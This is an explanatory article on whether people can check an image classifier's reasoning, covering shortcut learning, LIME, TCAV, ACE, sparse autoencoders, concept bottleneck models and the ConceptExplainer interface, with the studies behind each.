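# Human inspection of model explanations: can non-experts check a classifier's reasoning?

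## What it means to check a classifier's reasons

Human inspection of model explanations means showing people an account of how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs, so that they can judge whether its reasons are sensible. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one category from a fixed list, such as "husky" or "wolf". Some of the tools are meant for non-experts, people without training in machine learning. For example, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, built an interface that lets non-experts explore whether a network recognises tigers mainly by their stripes or by the bushes behind them. A person looking at such a display judges several things at once, and may get one right and another wrong.

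### How a classifier can be right for a bad reason

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which process these numbers in a series of steps called layers. In a typical layer, the network multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. A layer's outputs for a given picture are called activations. In early layers, a high activation tends to occur when the picture contains something simple, such as an edge or a patch of colour. In later layers, it may occur when the picture contains a texture, an eye or a wheel. The last layer gives each category a score, and the network predicts the category with the highest score.

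A training program sets the weights. It runs the network on a large number of labelled pictures and keeps adjusting the weights so that the correct category scores higher. The developers hold back some of the labelled pictures to test the network afterwards. The network's accuracy is the share of these pictures that it gets right.

This procedure does not require the network to use the animal, because any pattern in the pixels that goes with the right label will work. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: use the shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or the location. The network learned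 to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes moved. If the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, measuring accuracy cannot show which of the three rules the network uses.

Location was a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray, and did poorly on scans from new hospitals. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, describe cancer detectors that had picked up a laboratory's staining pattern. They also cite a model from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in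 *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, that predicted "horse" from a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, cite a skin-cancer network that, despite being certified, gave higher melanoma scores when a surgeon had drawn on the skin. The markings cut its specificity, the share of harmless lesions that it correctly classed as harmless, from 84.1% to 45.8%.

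### The husky and wolf study

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) contains the best-known demonstration that an explanation can expose a shortcut. The researchers deliberately built a bad classifier. They chose 20 training pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on the activations from an early layer of Inception, an existing Google network. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

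The explanations came from LIME, which the same paper introduced. LIME divides a picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of patches to make many altered copies, and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then gives each patch a weight, so that the weights of the visible patches add up to roughly the classifier's score. To do this, it minimizes the total of π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all copies, where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's score for an altered copy *z* and *g*(*z*) is the sum of the weights of its visible patches. The factor π(*z*) is larger for copies that resemble the original, so the weights describe the classifier's behaviour near that one picture and perhaps nowhere else. The user sees only the few patches that count most towards the prediction.

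The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. The classifier was right about eight, but it mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

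| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the study was small. It had no comparison group that looked at the ten pictures twice without explanations, and no sound model that the students could have wrongly rejected. It also didn't test non-experts. Ribeiro and colleagues chose machine learning students because the task takes some familiarity with spurious correlations and with how models generalise. After the explanations, three students still trusted the model, but only two had failed to name snow, so at least one student recognised what the model was using and trusted it anyway.

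### Three questions in one look

The students were also in a lucky position, because the highlighted snow really was what the classifier used. The experimenters knew this, having built it that way. In ordinary use nobody knows it, and three questions need separate answers:

- Is the prediction right?
- Is the explanation a correct description of what the model computed?
- Is the reason that it reports a good one?

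The snow detector classified eight of the ten animals correctly, but its reason was bad for all ten. Conversely, a model with good reasons can still misclassify a blurred picture.

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it looks convincing to a person, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that the two properties need separate tests, and that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as dependent on each user's knowledge and biases, which is why a user study can measure it.

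Crossing the two properties gives four cases. Suppose a user is looking at an explanation of a "wolf" prediction:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The display highlights the wolf's face, and the model uses the face. The user accepts a sound model. | The display highlights the face, but the model uses the snow. The user accepts a flawed model. |
| **Implausible** | The display highlights the snow, and the model uses the snow. The user rejects a flawed model. | The display highlights the snow, but the model uses the face. The user rejects a sound model. |

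The top right cell is the dangerous one because the user has looked, is satisfied, and has no reason to look again. The check has then made a bad model seem safer than it did with no explanation. In both bottom cells, the user has seen something odd and has a reason to look further. Jacovi and Goldberg give the case of a judge who reads a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination in that case. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a doctor who follows flawed treatment advice because the explanation happens to agree with what the doctor already believes, even though the model does not.

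False alarms also do harm, since a hospital that discards a good diagnostic model loses its diagnoses. But a false alarm at least leaves a visible dispute that somebody can investigate.

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) point out that an odd-looking explanation may come from a bad model or from a bad explanation method, and that people cannot tell which just by looking at it. Researchers themselves had often relied on little more than looking. Of the more than 300 papers in that review that introduced an explanation method, all from 2014 to 2020, one in three offered only hand-picked examples as evidence.

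Rewarding explanations for looking right can penalise accurate ones. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, took a classifier of handwritten digits simple enough that anyone can read its reasons directly off its weights. They altered it so that the top left pixel, far from the digit, contributed most to the score of every category. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The share of explanations whose highest-ranked pixel lay on or around the digit, a common measure of quality, fell from 100% to 0%, although the explanations were exactly as faithful as before. The example is a little artificial, because the pixel raised all the scores equally and so never affected which digit the classifier chose. But it shows that "what the model uses" can mean either what adds to a score or what affects the answer, and a user will usually want to know the latter.

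Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Six years later, researchers still have no agreed way to measure that. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

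### What makes a reason a good one

Even a user with a faithful explanation has to decide whether the reason is reasonable, and people mean different things by that.

People who call a classifier's reason good may mean that it matches their own. This is probably the standard most people use by default. Someone who recognises a tiger by its stripes expects the network to do the same. The comparison is quick and needs no further data. But Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", and in medicine the developers may want a model that outperforms people and therefore works differently. The standard can also be too lenient. People recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, so "grass" may seem to a user like a natural enough reason to say "cow".

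A stricter standard requires the feature to be causally relevant to the task, which Delzer and Bender describe as the common goal of research on shortcuts. A laboratory's stain may accompany cancer in the data, but it fails this standard because the tumour did not produce it. Applying the standard takes knowledge of the subject that the display does not supply.

The remaining standard is that the reason should hold up in new conditions. This can be tested without asking for anyone's opinion, for example by photographing the cow on a beach or using scans from another hospital. Choosing the conditions is difficult, because a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows can still do well on new photos if they were all taken in pastures.

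Snow fails by all three standards, which makes the husky classifier an unusually easy case. Real models' reasons are more mixed. Rahman and colleagues recount an earlier audit of five skin-lesion classifiers, in which dermatologists judged computer-altered images. The classifiers used pigmentation patterns in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but they also used the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, so neither yes nor no would accurately answer whether their reasons were sensible.

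Some useful features also look odd to people, or look like nothing at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier go wrong. They traced these errors to features that are highly predictive in standard datasets but brittle, and incomprehensible to people. According to the account of the experiments in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), networks trained only on adversarial images did well on ordinary new ones, and networks deprived of such features became harder to fool but less accurate. People might use these features too if they could see them, and in that case it is hard to call the features illegitimate merely because they look strange.

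*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether such noise-like patterns are as useful as natural features, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) takes the middle position that networks can learn these features, but some adversarial examples do not exploit them and are instead blind spots of one set of weights.

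More recent work has found this kind of hidden shortcut in ordinary photographs. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces left by JPEG compression and by the camera. In large web collections, these traces correlate with subject matter. Pictures of football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers recompressed the training pictures of a standard dataset, ImageNet, and tied each category to its own compression setting with varying strength. When the tie was strong, accuracy dropped on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures with the same tie, so the network had learned to use the compression traces. Common sense about huskies doesn't help a user find this shortcut, because it doesn't correspond to anything visible in the picture, such as a patch of snow.

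### Why ask non-experts at all

The simplest argument for asking non-experts is that they are often experts in something else. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to ranking people on a single scale from novice to expert. They separate knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the subject matter and of the social setting, and they count lived experience as knowledge. On this view, a doctor, a patient and a nurse are all "end users" of a diagnostic model, but they differ in what they know and what they need from an explanation.

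Ribeiro and colleagues found some evidence that subject knowledge can be enough. Their text classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism". It scored 94.0% on the usual test but only 57.3% on a new collection of religious and atheist websites, because it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly always atheist ones. A second version, trained on cleaned data, scored lower on the usual test (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%). Crowd workers with basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning compared explanations from the two versions and were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world. In another experiment, similar workers marked words for deletion over three rounds, taking just under 11 minutes in total, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites. Both tasks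 were easier than the husky one in that workers could read the words in the explanations, whereas someone has to interpret an image patch. In the first task, workers could also compare a worse model with a better one.

The other argument is that non-experts bear the consequences. European law already gives some of them a right to an explanation. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month contract by an Austrian phone company because of an automated credit score. The court held that the customer must be able to understand and challenge the decision, and that handing over an algorithm does not achieve this. It also required a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied". The case is about credit, not pictures, but under the ruling an explanation must be both understandable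 to an ordinary person and true of the system that made the decision.

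## How concepts are found in a network and scored

LIME explains one picture at a time, whereas concept-based methods try to describe how a network treats a whole category. They use features that a person can recognise, such as stripes or snow, and that researchers can match to a pattern in the network's activations. ConceptExplainer, the interface that Huang and colleagues built for non-experts, combines two such methods. ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) cuts up a category's pictures and sorts the pieces into groups. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) then scores each group for its influence on the network's predictions. Both methods have settings that can change which concepts the user is given to judge.

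### Finding concepts by cutting up pictures

TCAV on its own can only test concepts that somebody has thought of and collected examples for. A tester who never thinks of copyright tags will not find out that a network uses them to recognise horses. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, designed ACE to find candidates without this help. It takes a trained network and a set of pictures from one category, and goes through these steps:

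1. A program divides each picture into patches, as LIME does. It does this three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 patches, because small patches tend to catch colours and textures, while large ones catch parts and whole objects.
2. ACE crops out each patch, fills the space around it with grey, resizes the result to the picture size that the network accepts, and runs it through the network. It records the activations in one layer.
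3. A clustering algorithm called *k*-means groups patches with similar activations. It starts with a fixed number of group centres, assigns each patch to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats.
4. ACE discards the patches furthest from their group's centre, and then whole groups that are small or come from only a few pictures.
5. TCAV scores the remaining groups, which become the category's concepts.

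The groups have no names. A user looks at some patches from a group and decides that they show, say, "stripes".

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 50 pictures per category, cutting each picture up in three ways to get about 7,250 patches. ACE sorted these into 25 groups and kept the 40 patches nearest the centre of each, at most 1,000 in all, or about one in seven. Most of the discarded patches are probably clutter, but ACE can also discard a rare shortcut. As an example of what ACE should remove, the paper gives patches of grass that occur in a single picture of a police van.

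The surviving groups looked coherent to people. Thirty participants correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts. When they described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For basketball pictures, the players' jerseys scored higher than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures the researchers inspected had a jersey in them. Removing the five highest-scoring concepts from pictures made the network misclassify more than 80% of those it had previously got right.

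ACE groups patches by the network's activations, and the resulting groups do not always match human categories. For one image class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents them differently or whether ACE should have merged them.

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, point out that cropping and resizing also distort a patch's proportions, discard its original size and add grey areas that can themselves influence the network. Their method uses the Segment Anything Model, a network trained to outline objects, and masks the rest of the picture inside the classifier instead of painting it grey. In a test with 41 people recruited online, participants found 67% of the new method's concepts recognisable,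 compared with 46% of ACE's. Given a picture with one region highlighted, they matched the region to the right concept out of five in 70% of cases with the new method and 43% with ACE.

ACE did much worse here than in the original study, where the figure was 99%, but the task was harder because all five candidates came from the same category and could look alike. The new method also clusters patches differently, so better outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

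ConceptExplainer runs ACE on GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. By default, it takes 50 pictures per category, cuts them into patches of the same three sizes, records activations in a middle layer called mixed4c, and makes 10 groups per category rather than 25. Huang and colleagues ran it on 143 randomly chosen categories and obtained 1,211 concepts. If ACE formed all 10 groups for every category, 1,430 in total, the filters removed about 15% of them.

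Because 1,211 unordered concepts are too many to look through, ConceptExplainer clusters them in a second step. This can group "snowy background" from the husky pictures with the same background from the wolf pictures, revealing a feature that the two categories share. Concepts count as alike if they share a cluster and as unrelated otherwise, with no degrees in between. The software suggests a number of clusters that separates the concepts well, but users can change it, so whether the two snow concepts appear as one shared feature may depend on the number chosen.

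### Turning examples into a direction and a score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV. The method needs examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things or the patches in one of ACE's groups, and random pictures for comparison. The network turns each example into a list of activations in the chosen layer. If the layer has 1,000 activations, each example becomes a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions.

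A simple classifier is then trained to separate the concept examples from the random pictures with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the vector of length 1 that is at right angles to this boundary and points towards the concept examples.

The next step measures what happens to the category's score when the activations move slightly in that direction. Write *a*(*x*) for the layer's activations for picture *x*, and *h* for the part of the network that turns these activations into the score for, say, "zebra". The picture's sensitivity to the concept is

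*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*a*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

This is a directional derivative. The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the zebra score rises as each activation in the layer increases, and its dot product with *v* gives how fast the score rises in the concept's direction. If the zebra score is 12.00 and a step of length 0.01 raises it to 12.02, the sensitivity is about 2. A negative sensitivity means the step lowers the score.

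The TCAV score for the whole category is the share of its pictures with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of the category's pictures with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of the category's pictures)

A score near 1 means a small step towards the concept almost always raises the category's score, and a score near 0 usually means the step almost always lowers it. A score of about 0.5 means the step has no consistent effect.

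Huang and colleagues loosely describe TCAV as using "pixel gradients", but the formula differentiates with respect to the layer's activations. A positive sensitivity shows only that the zebra score would rise if the activations moved a little in the direction that the classifier found for "stripes", not that the concept is present in the picture. The network may never produce those shifted activations for any real picture.

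### Why two concepts can both score 0.9

The TCAV score counts how often a concept raises the category's score and ignores how much it raises it. Suppose someone tests two concepts on 50 pictures of zebras, with these invented results:

| | "Stripes" | "Dry grass" |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in 45 pictures | +2 | +0.01 |
| Sensitivity in the other 5 | −2 | −0.01 |
| TCAV score | 45/50 = 0.9 | 45/50 = 0.9 |
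| Average sensitivity | 1.6 | 0.008 |
| Change in zebra score for a step of 0.1, in the 45 pictures | +0.2 | +0.001 |

The network's zebra score is 200 times as sensitive to the stripes direction as to the grass direction, but the two concepts get the same concept score. A user who sees only the concept scores may conclude that the network relies on the background as much as on the animal, and reject a sound model. The scores can also lead a user to accept a flawed model. For example, a concept with a sensitivity of +0.01 in 45 of 50 pictures and −3 in the other five would score 0.9, even though its average effect would be negative.

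Kim and colleagues noted that their score depends only on the sign and that another measure could account for size. They preferred the share of pictures because it is easy to interpret for a whole category.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. Each picture contributes Φ(α*S*(*x*)) instead of 0 or 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the sensitivity is zero. A larger α makes the curve steeper. With α = 1, stripes in the example would score 0.88 and dry grass 0.50, the value for a neutral concept. A very large α brings back the original score and the tie.

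This version also deals with a problem in how the original formula treats sensitivities of zero. That formula counts only sensitivities above zero, so a concept with no effect on any picture scores 0, the same as a concept that always counts against the category.

### The test against random examples

A boundary classifier returns a direction for any set of pictures, even if they have nothing in common. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues keep the concept examples the same and repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times. Each run gives a slightly different vector and TCAV score. They then use a two-sided *t*-test to check whether the average score is so far from 0.5 that chance would rarely produce it. For example, the test removed a high score for "dotted" in the zebra category in one layer of GoogLeNet.

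ConceptExplainer fits 20 vectors for each concept, averages their scores and applies the same kind of test. Huang and colleagues print the threshold as "*p* > 0.01", which would keep the concepts that fail. They must mean *p* < 0.01, since they say that a meaningful concept's score should differ significantly from 0.5.

Passing the test shows that the score consistently differs from 0.5, but the concept may still matter little. Suppose 20 runs average 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then *t* = (0.55 − 0.50) / (0.05/√20) ≈ 4.5, which is significant at the 0.01 level, even though the concept raises the category's score for only about 55% of the pictures. The dry grass in the earlier example could also pass if its tiny effect kept the same sign from run to run.

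Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a tester may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another for the same network and concept, and so reach contradictory conclusions. They proved that the variance of the vector shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random pictures, and confirmed this on images, text and other data. The variance of the sensitivities shrinks at the same rate. The variance of the TCAV score may not, because a sensitivity close to zero can change sign when the vector changes slightly, which turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. For such concepts, averaging over more runs reduces the variance of the score, but using more random pictures does not.

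Schnoor and colleagues disagree with the usual way of averaging, because dividing a fixed supply of examples among 20 runs leaves fewer for each vector and makes it noisier. This problem is worst for borderline concepts, where a user most needs a reliable answer. The researchers instead recommend fitting one vector to all the examples and using the gradual count.

### How layers and example pictures change the result

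Someone has to choose which layer to search for the concept. Kim and colleagues found that the boundary classifier recognised colours easily throughout the network, but recognised people and objects more easily in later layers. The scores also changed with depth. For zebras, "striped" was influential in the earlier layers, whereas for ping-pong balls the influence of a concept based on people's race grew towards the output.

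Networks usually compute the class scores as weighted sums of the values in the last layer before them, so the gradient of a class score at that layer is the same for every picture. The sensitivity to a concept vector is then also the same for every picture, so a single vector can only give a TCAV score of 0 or 1.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) advises fitting concept vectors in several layers, because different layers can represent different aspects of the same concept. It also warns that a positive score may be due to a related concept, and that a vector can depend on where in the picture the concept appears. If most of the pictures used to define "snow" show it on the ground, the vector may partly represent "something pale at the bottom".

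The example pictures, known as the probe dataset, can matter even more. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) took one network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice with each of several methods. One explanation used pictures from ADE20k, a dataset in which people have labelled objects and parts, and the other used pictures from Pascal, a similar dataset.

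For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the two vectors for each of 32 concepts that occurred in both datasets. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was below 0.1, so the direction for a concept such as "ceiling" or "box" was almost entirely different depending on the pictures that defined it. The boundary classifiers could distinguish most of the concepts well within their own dataset, so the low similarity was not simply due to bad classifiers. They suspect that it comes from differences in the datasets' contents. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

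They found similar disagreements with a simpler method that predicts the network's output from lists of labelled objects. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for a hockey arena included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". A user would probably accept the network after seeing the ADE20k list and reject the same network after seeing the Pascal list. The researchers recommend probe pictures that resemble the training data. ACE comes closer to this than a borrowed dataset does, because it takes its patches from pictures of the category itself, but it can only find concepts that take the form of a patch of pixels.

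Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether networks could be using some of the concepts at all. An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet and the shower" suggests that the network first detects the toilet and the shower and then infers the room. This is hard to believe if the toilet is harder to detect than the room. To check, they trained simple classifiers to recognise the concepts from another network's activations, and compared them with the scene network on a scale where 100 is perfect:

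| Category or concept | Score |
|---|---|
| Bathroom (the category) | 43.3 |
| Toilet | 39.9 |
| Shower | 18.8 |
| Countertop | 12.6 |
| Bathtub | 11.1 |
| Screen door | 9.6 |

The five most important concepts in the explanation of "bathroom" were all harder to recognise than bathrooms. Across the whole collection, the median score was 7.6 for concepts and 37.5 for scenes. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a full network was trained to recognise the scenes, while the concepts were recognised by a simple classifier using activations learned for another task. However, using activations from a scene network made no significant difference. The result suggests that such explanations may include objects that merely tend to occur in bathrooms, though it does not prove that the network ignores toilets.

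### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds directions in a layer, called features, without needing concept examples or pictures cut into pieces. This small extra network is trained to express the layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers use it because a single unit in the layer often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the unit hard to name.

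In a common version, the autoencoder takes a list of activations *x* and computes

*z* = TopK(*W*₁(*x* − *b*)),  *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*

The matrix *W*₁ turns the activations into a much longer list of feature values. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero. Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature, and the autoencoder adds up the directions of the few active features to get *x̂*, an approximation of the original activations *x*. Training adjusts *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b* to make *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Training does not require a feature to mean anything to a person, so researchers check afterwards whether it does by looking at the pictures or patches that activate it most.

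*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studied the features of vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into a grid of square patches and process them together. The researchers mixed displays of autoencoder features with displays of the network's original activations, 640 per layer, and rated them without knowing which was which. Sixteen participants who were not experts in this research also rated displays. Both groups gave 1 to displays they could interpret, 0.5 to doubtful ones and 0 to the rest. In every layer, the features were easier to interpret than the original activations.

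The researchers then labelled 6,600 features by hand. Early layers had features for colours and lines, including one for L-shaped corners that failed when a corner straddled two patches of the grid. Later layers had features for objects and their parts, such as the foreheads of various animals. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features such as vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects. ConceptExplainer's default layer is also in the middle of its network, GoogLeNet, but that is a different type of network and may not follow the same pattern.

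These ratings show that features are more readable than raw activations, which is a low standard. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether a description of a feature is enough to predict when it will be active. They described the parts of each picture in words, then gave a language model the descriptions of five pictures and the feature's values. The model had to name the concept and use that name to predict the feature's values in ten more pictures. A feature's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

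In tests of 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, the autoencoders accounted for 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations, but their average interpretability scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a layer's activations accurately with features that are hard to interpret. Other common measures of feature quality mostly did not agree with the interpretability score or with each other.

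The scores may understate how readable the features are, because a verbal description of a picture leaves out visual detail. As a check, the researchers gave 16 people a similar task for two features. Most people correctly identified them as "branches" and "water", but their predictions of the features' values scored only 0.51 and 0.63 on average, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Two features are too few to settle the question, but they illustrate that someone can name a feature sensibly and still be unsure when it will be active.

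Another problem is that one visual concept may be split across several features. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, describe features for grass or a ceiling that cover only part of the surface, with holes where other features are active instead. They trace this to the training procedure, which treats every patch of the picture separately. Shuffling the patches would not change the training objective, so training does not reward a feature for covering a whole lawn rather than scattered bits.

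Such splitting can mislead users. A user who sees holes in a map may think the network overlooks part of the lawn. If five features share the influence of grass, each may also look too weak to worry about, even though together they are a serious shortcut.

Mencattini and colleagues changed the autoencoder's training so that neighbouring patches tend to share features, while a separate component handles edges and small details. On artificial data with known concepts, this method recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On a real network, the features matched labelled regions better, but the autoencoder reproduced fine detail less accurately.

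After an autoencoder finds the features, researchers have to estimate how much each one affects the prediction. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* multiplies a gradient by the difference between the feature's value in the picture and its median value in the dataset. This keeps the size of the effect, which the TCAV score discards, and gives little weight to a feature whose value in the picture is close to its median.

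### Concept bottleneck models

All these methods look for concepts in a network that was trained without them, and the network may not have learned the concepts that a user cares about. A concept bottleneck model has them built in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

*y* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

Here *x* is the picture, *g* predicts the value of each named concept, and *f* computes the label *y* from these values alone. For a knee X-ray, *g* might estimate the size of bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint, and *f* would grade the arthritis from those estimates. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) still uses this definition, and calls *g* the concept encoder and *f* the classifier head. A user can also change a concept's value and have the model recompute the label, which is called an intervention.

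The training pictures need labels for the concepts as well as for the category, which can take a lot of work. Koh and colleagues used about 36,000 knee X-rays labelled with 10 clinical concepts, and nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird labels were unreliable, so they gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label, even in a photograph that hid the wings.

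They compared three ways of training the two parts. They could train *g* and *f* separately, with *f* learning from the correct concept values. They could train *g* first and let *f* learn from its predictions, mistakes included. Or they could train both together and minimise

(error in the label) + λ · (total error in the concepts)

where a larger λ makes the model pay more attention to the concepts. On the X-rays, joint training gave a slightly smaller typical error than an ordinary network, 0.418 against 0.441 on the scale of grades. On the birds, it misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, against 17.5% for the ordinary network and 24.0% when the parts were trained separately. The cost in accuracy was therefore nothing in one task and modest in the other.

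Koh and colleagues also tried using simple classifiers to read the concepts from ordinary networks, much as TCAV does. For birds, these classifiers got 9.3% of the attribute values wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. So some concepts that people consider important for a task may be hard to find as directions in an ordinary network, even with carefully chosen examples.

The label in a bottleneck model certainly depends on the concept values, but those values may not mean what their names suggest. Joint training can adjust them to improve the label, and they can carry information beyond the named concept, which researchers call leakage. The step from picture to concepts, *g*, is still an ordinary neural network. If bone spurs were more common in X-rays from one hospital, *g* could learn to recognise the hospital, and the display would still show "bone spur". Koh and colleagues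 acknowledge that a model with such a shortcut can predict the concepts accurately on test pictures with the same bias.

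## The class-level view and the instance-level view

A class-level view shows the concepts that influence a model's predictions for a whole category, such as "zebra". An instance-level view shows the concepts or image regions that influence one prediction. LIME gives only an instance-level view, while a list of TCAV scores gives only a class-level view. ConceptExplainer puts both views on one screen, so a user can start from a category and click through to a single picture.

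### ConceptExplainer's screen

The screen has three main panels, with categories on the left, concepts on the right, and the two combined in the middle. A bar across the top holds the settings, such as the network layer and the number of concept clusters.

The left panel helps the user choose categories. A histogram shows how accurately the network classifies them, and the user can select part of it to keep, for example, only those with low accuracy. A map below it places two categories close together if the network's average activations for them are similar. Each circle on the map groups neighbouring categories. Its size shows how many it contains, and its colour shows their average accuracy. Further down, a table called a confusion matrix counts how many pictures with one label the network assigned to another category. Clicking a number opens those pictures.

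The right panel maps all the concepts as hexagonal tiles, with dark borders between clusters of similar concepts. In an earlier version, Huang and colleagues drew the concepts as points, but these overlapped and users would have had trouble selecting a cluster. Clicking a cluster opens a chart of its concepts in order of influence, and clicking a concept opens all its image patches. The user can also type a note on each cluster, which is useful because the concepts have no names.

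In the middle, each selected category has a card that shows each of its concepts as a dot. The dot's position and colour show the concept's TCAV score, from red below 0.5 to blue above it. Dots in the same row belong to the same cluster, and a line joins them if they are on different cards. For example, a line between the cards for "police van" and "beach wagon" may mean that both categories have a concept that looks like car windows.

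Clicking a card's title opens a list of that category's concepts, with the highest TCAV score at the top. Each row shows five sample patches and a button for more. This is the simplest form of the class-level view, and a non-expert can read it without knowing what a layer is.

The instance-level view is immediately to the right of this list. The rows continue into a matrix where each column represents a picture and each cell's colour shows the concept's influence on that picture's prediction. A tick or a cross above the column shows whether the prediction was correct. The columns run from the most confident correct prediction on the left to the most confident wrong one on the right, so a user who never scrolls sees only confident, correct predictions.

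Clicking on a column opens a card with the picture, its label, the network's prediction and its confidence. The user can outline the concept patches in the picture, and a chart below shows each concept's influence on this one prediction.

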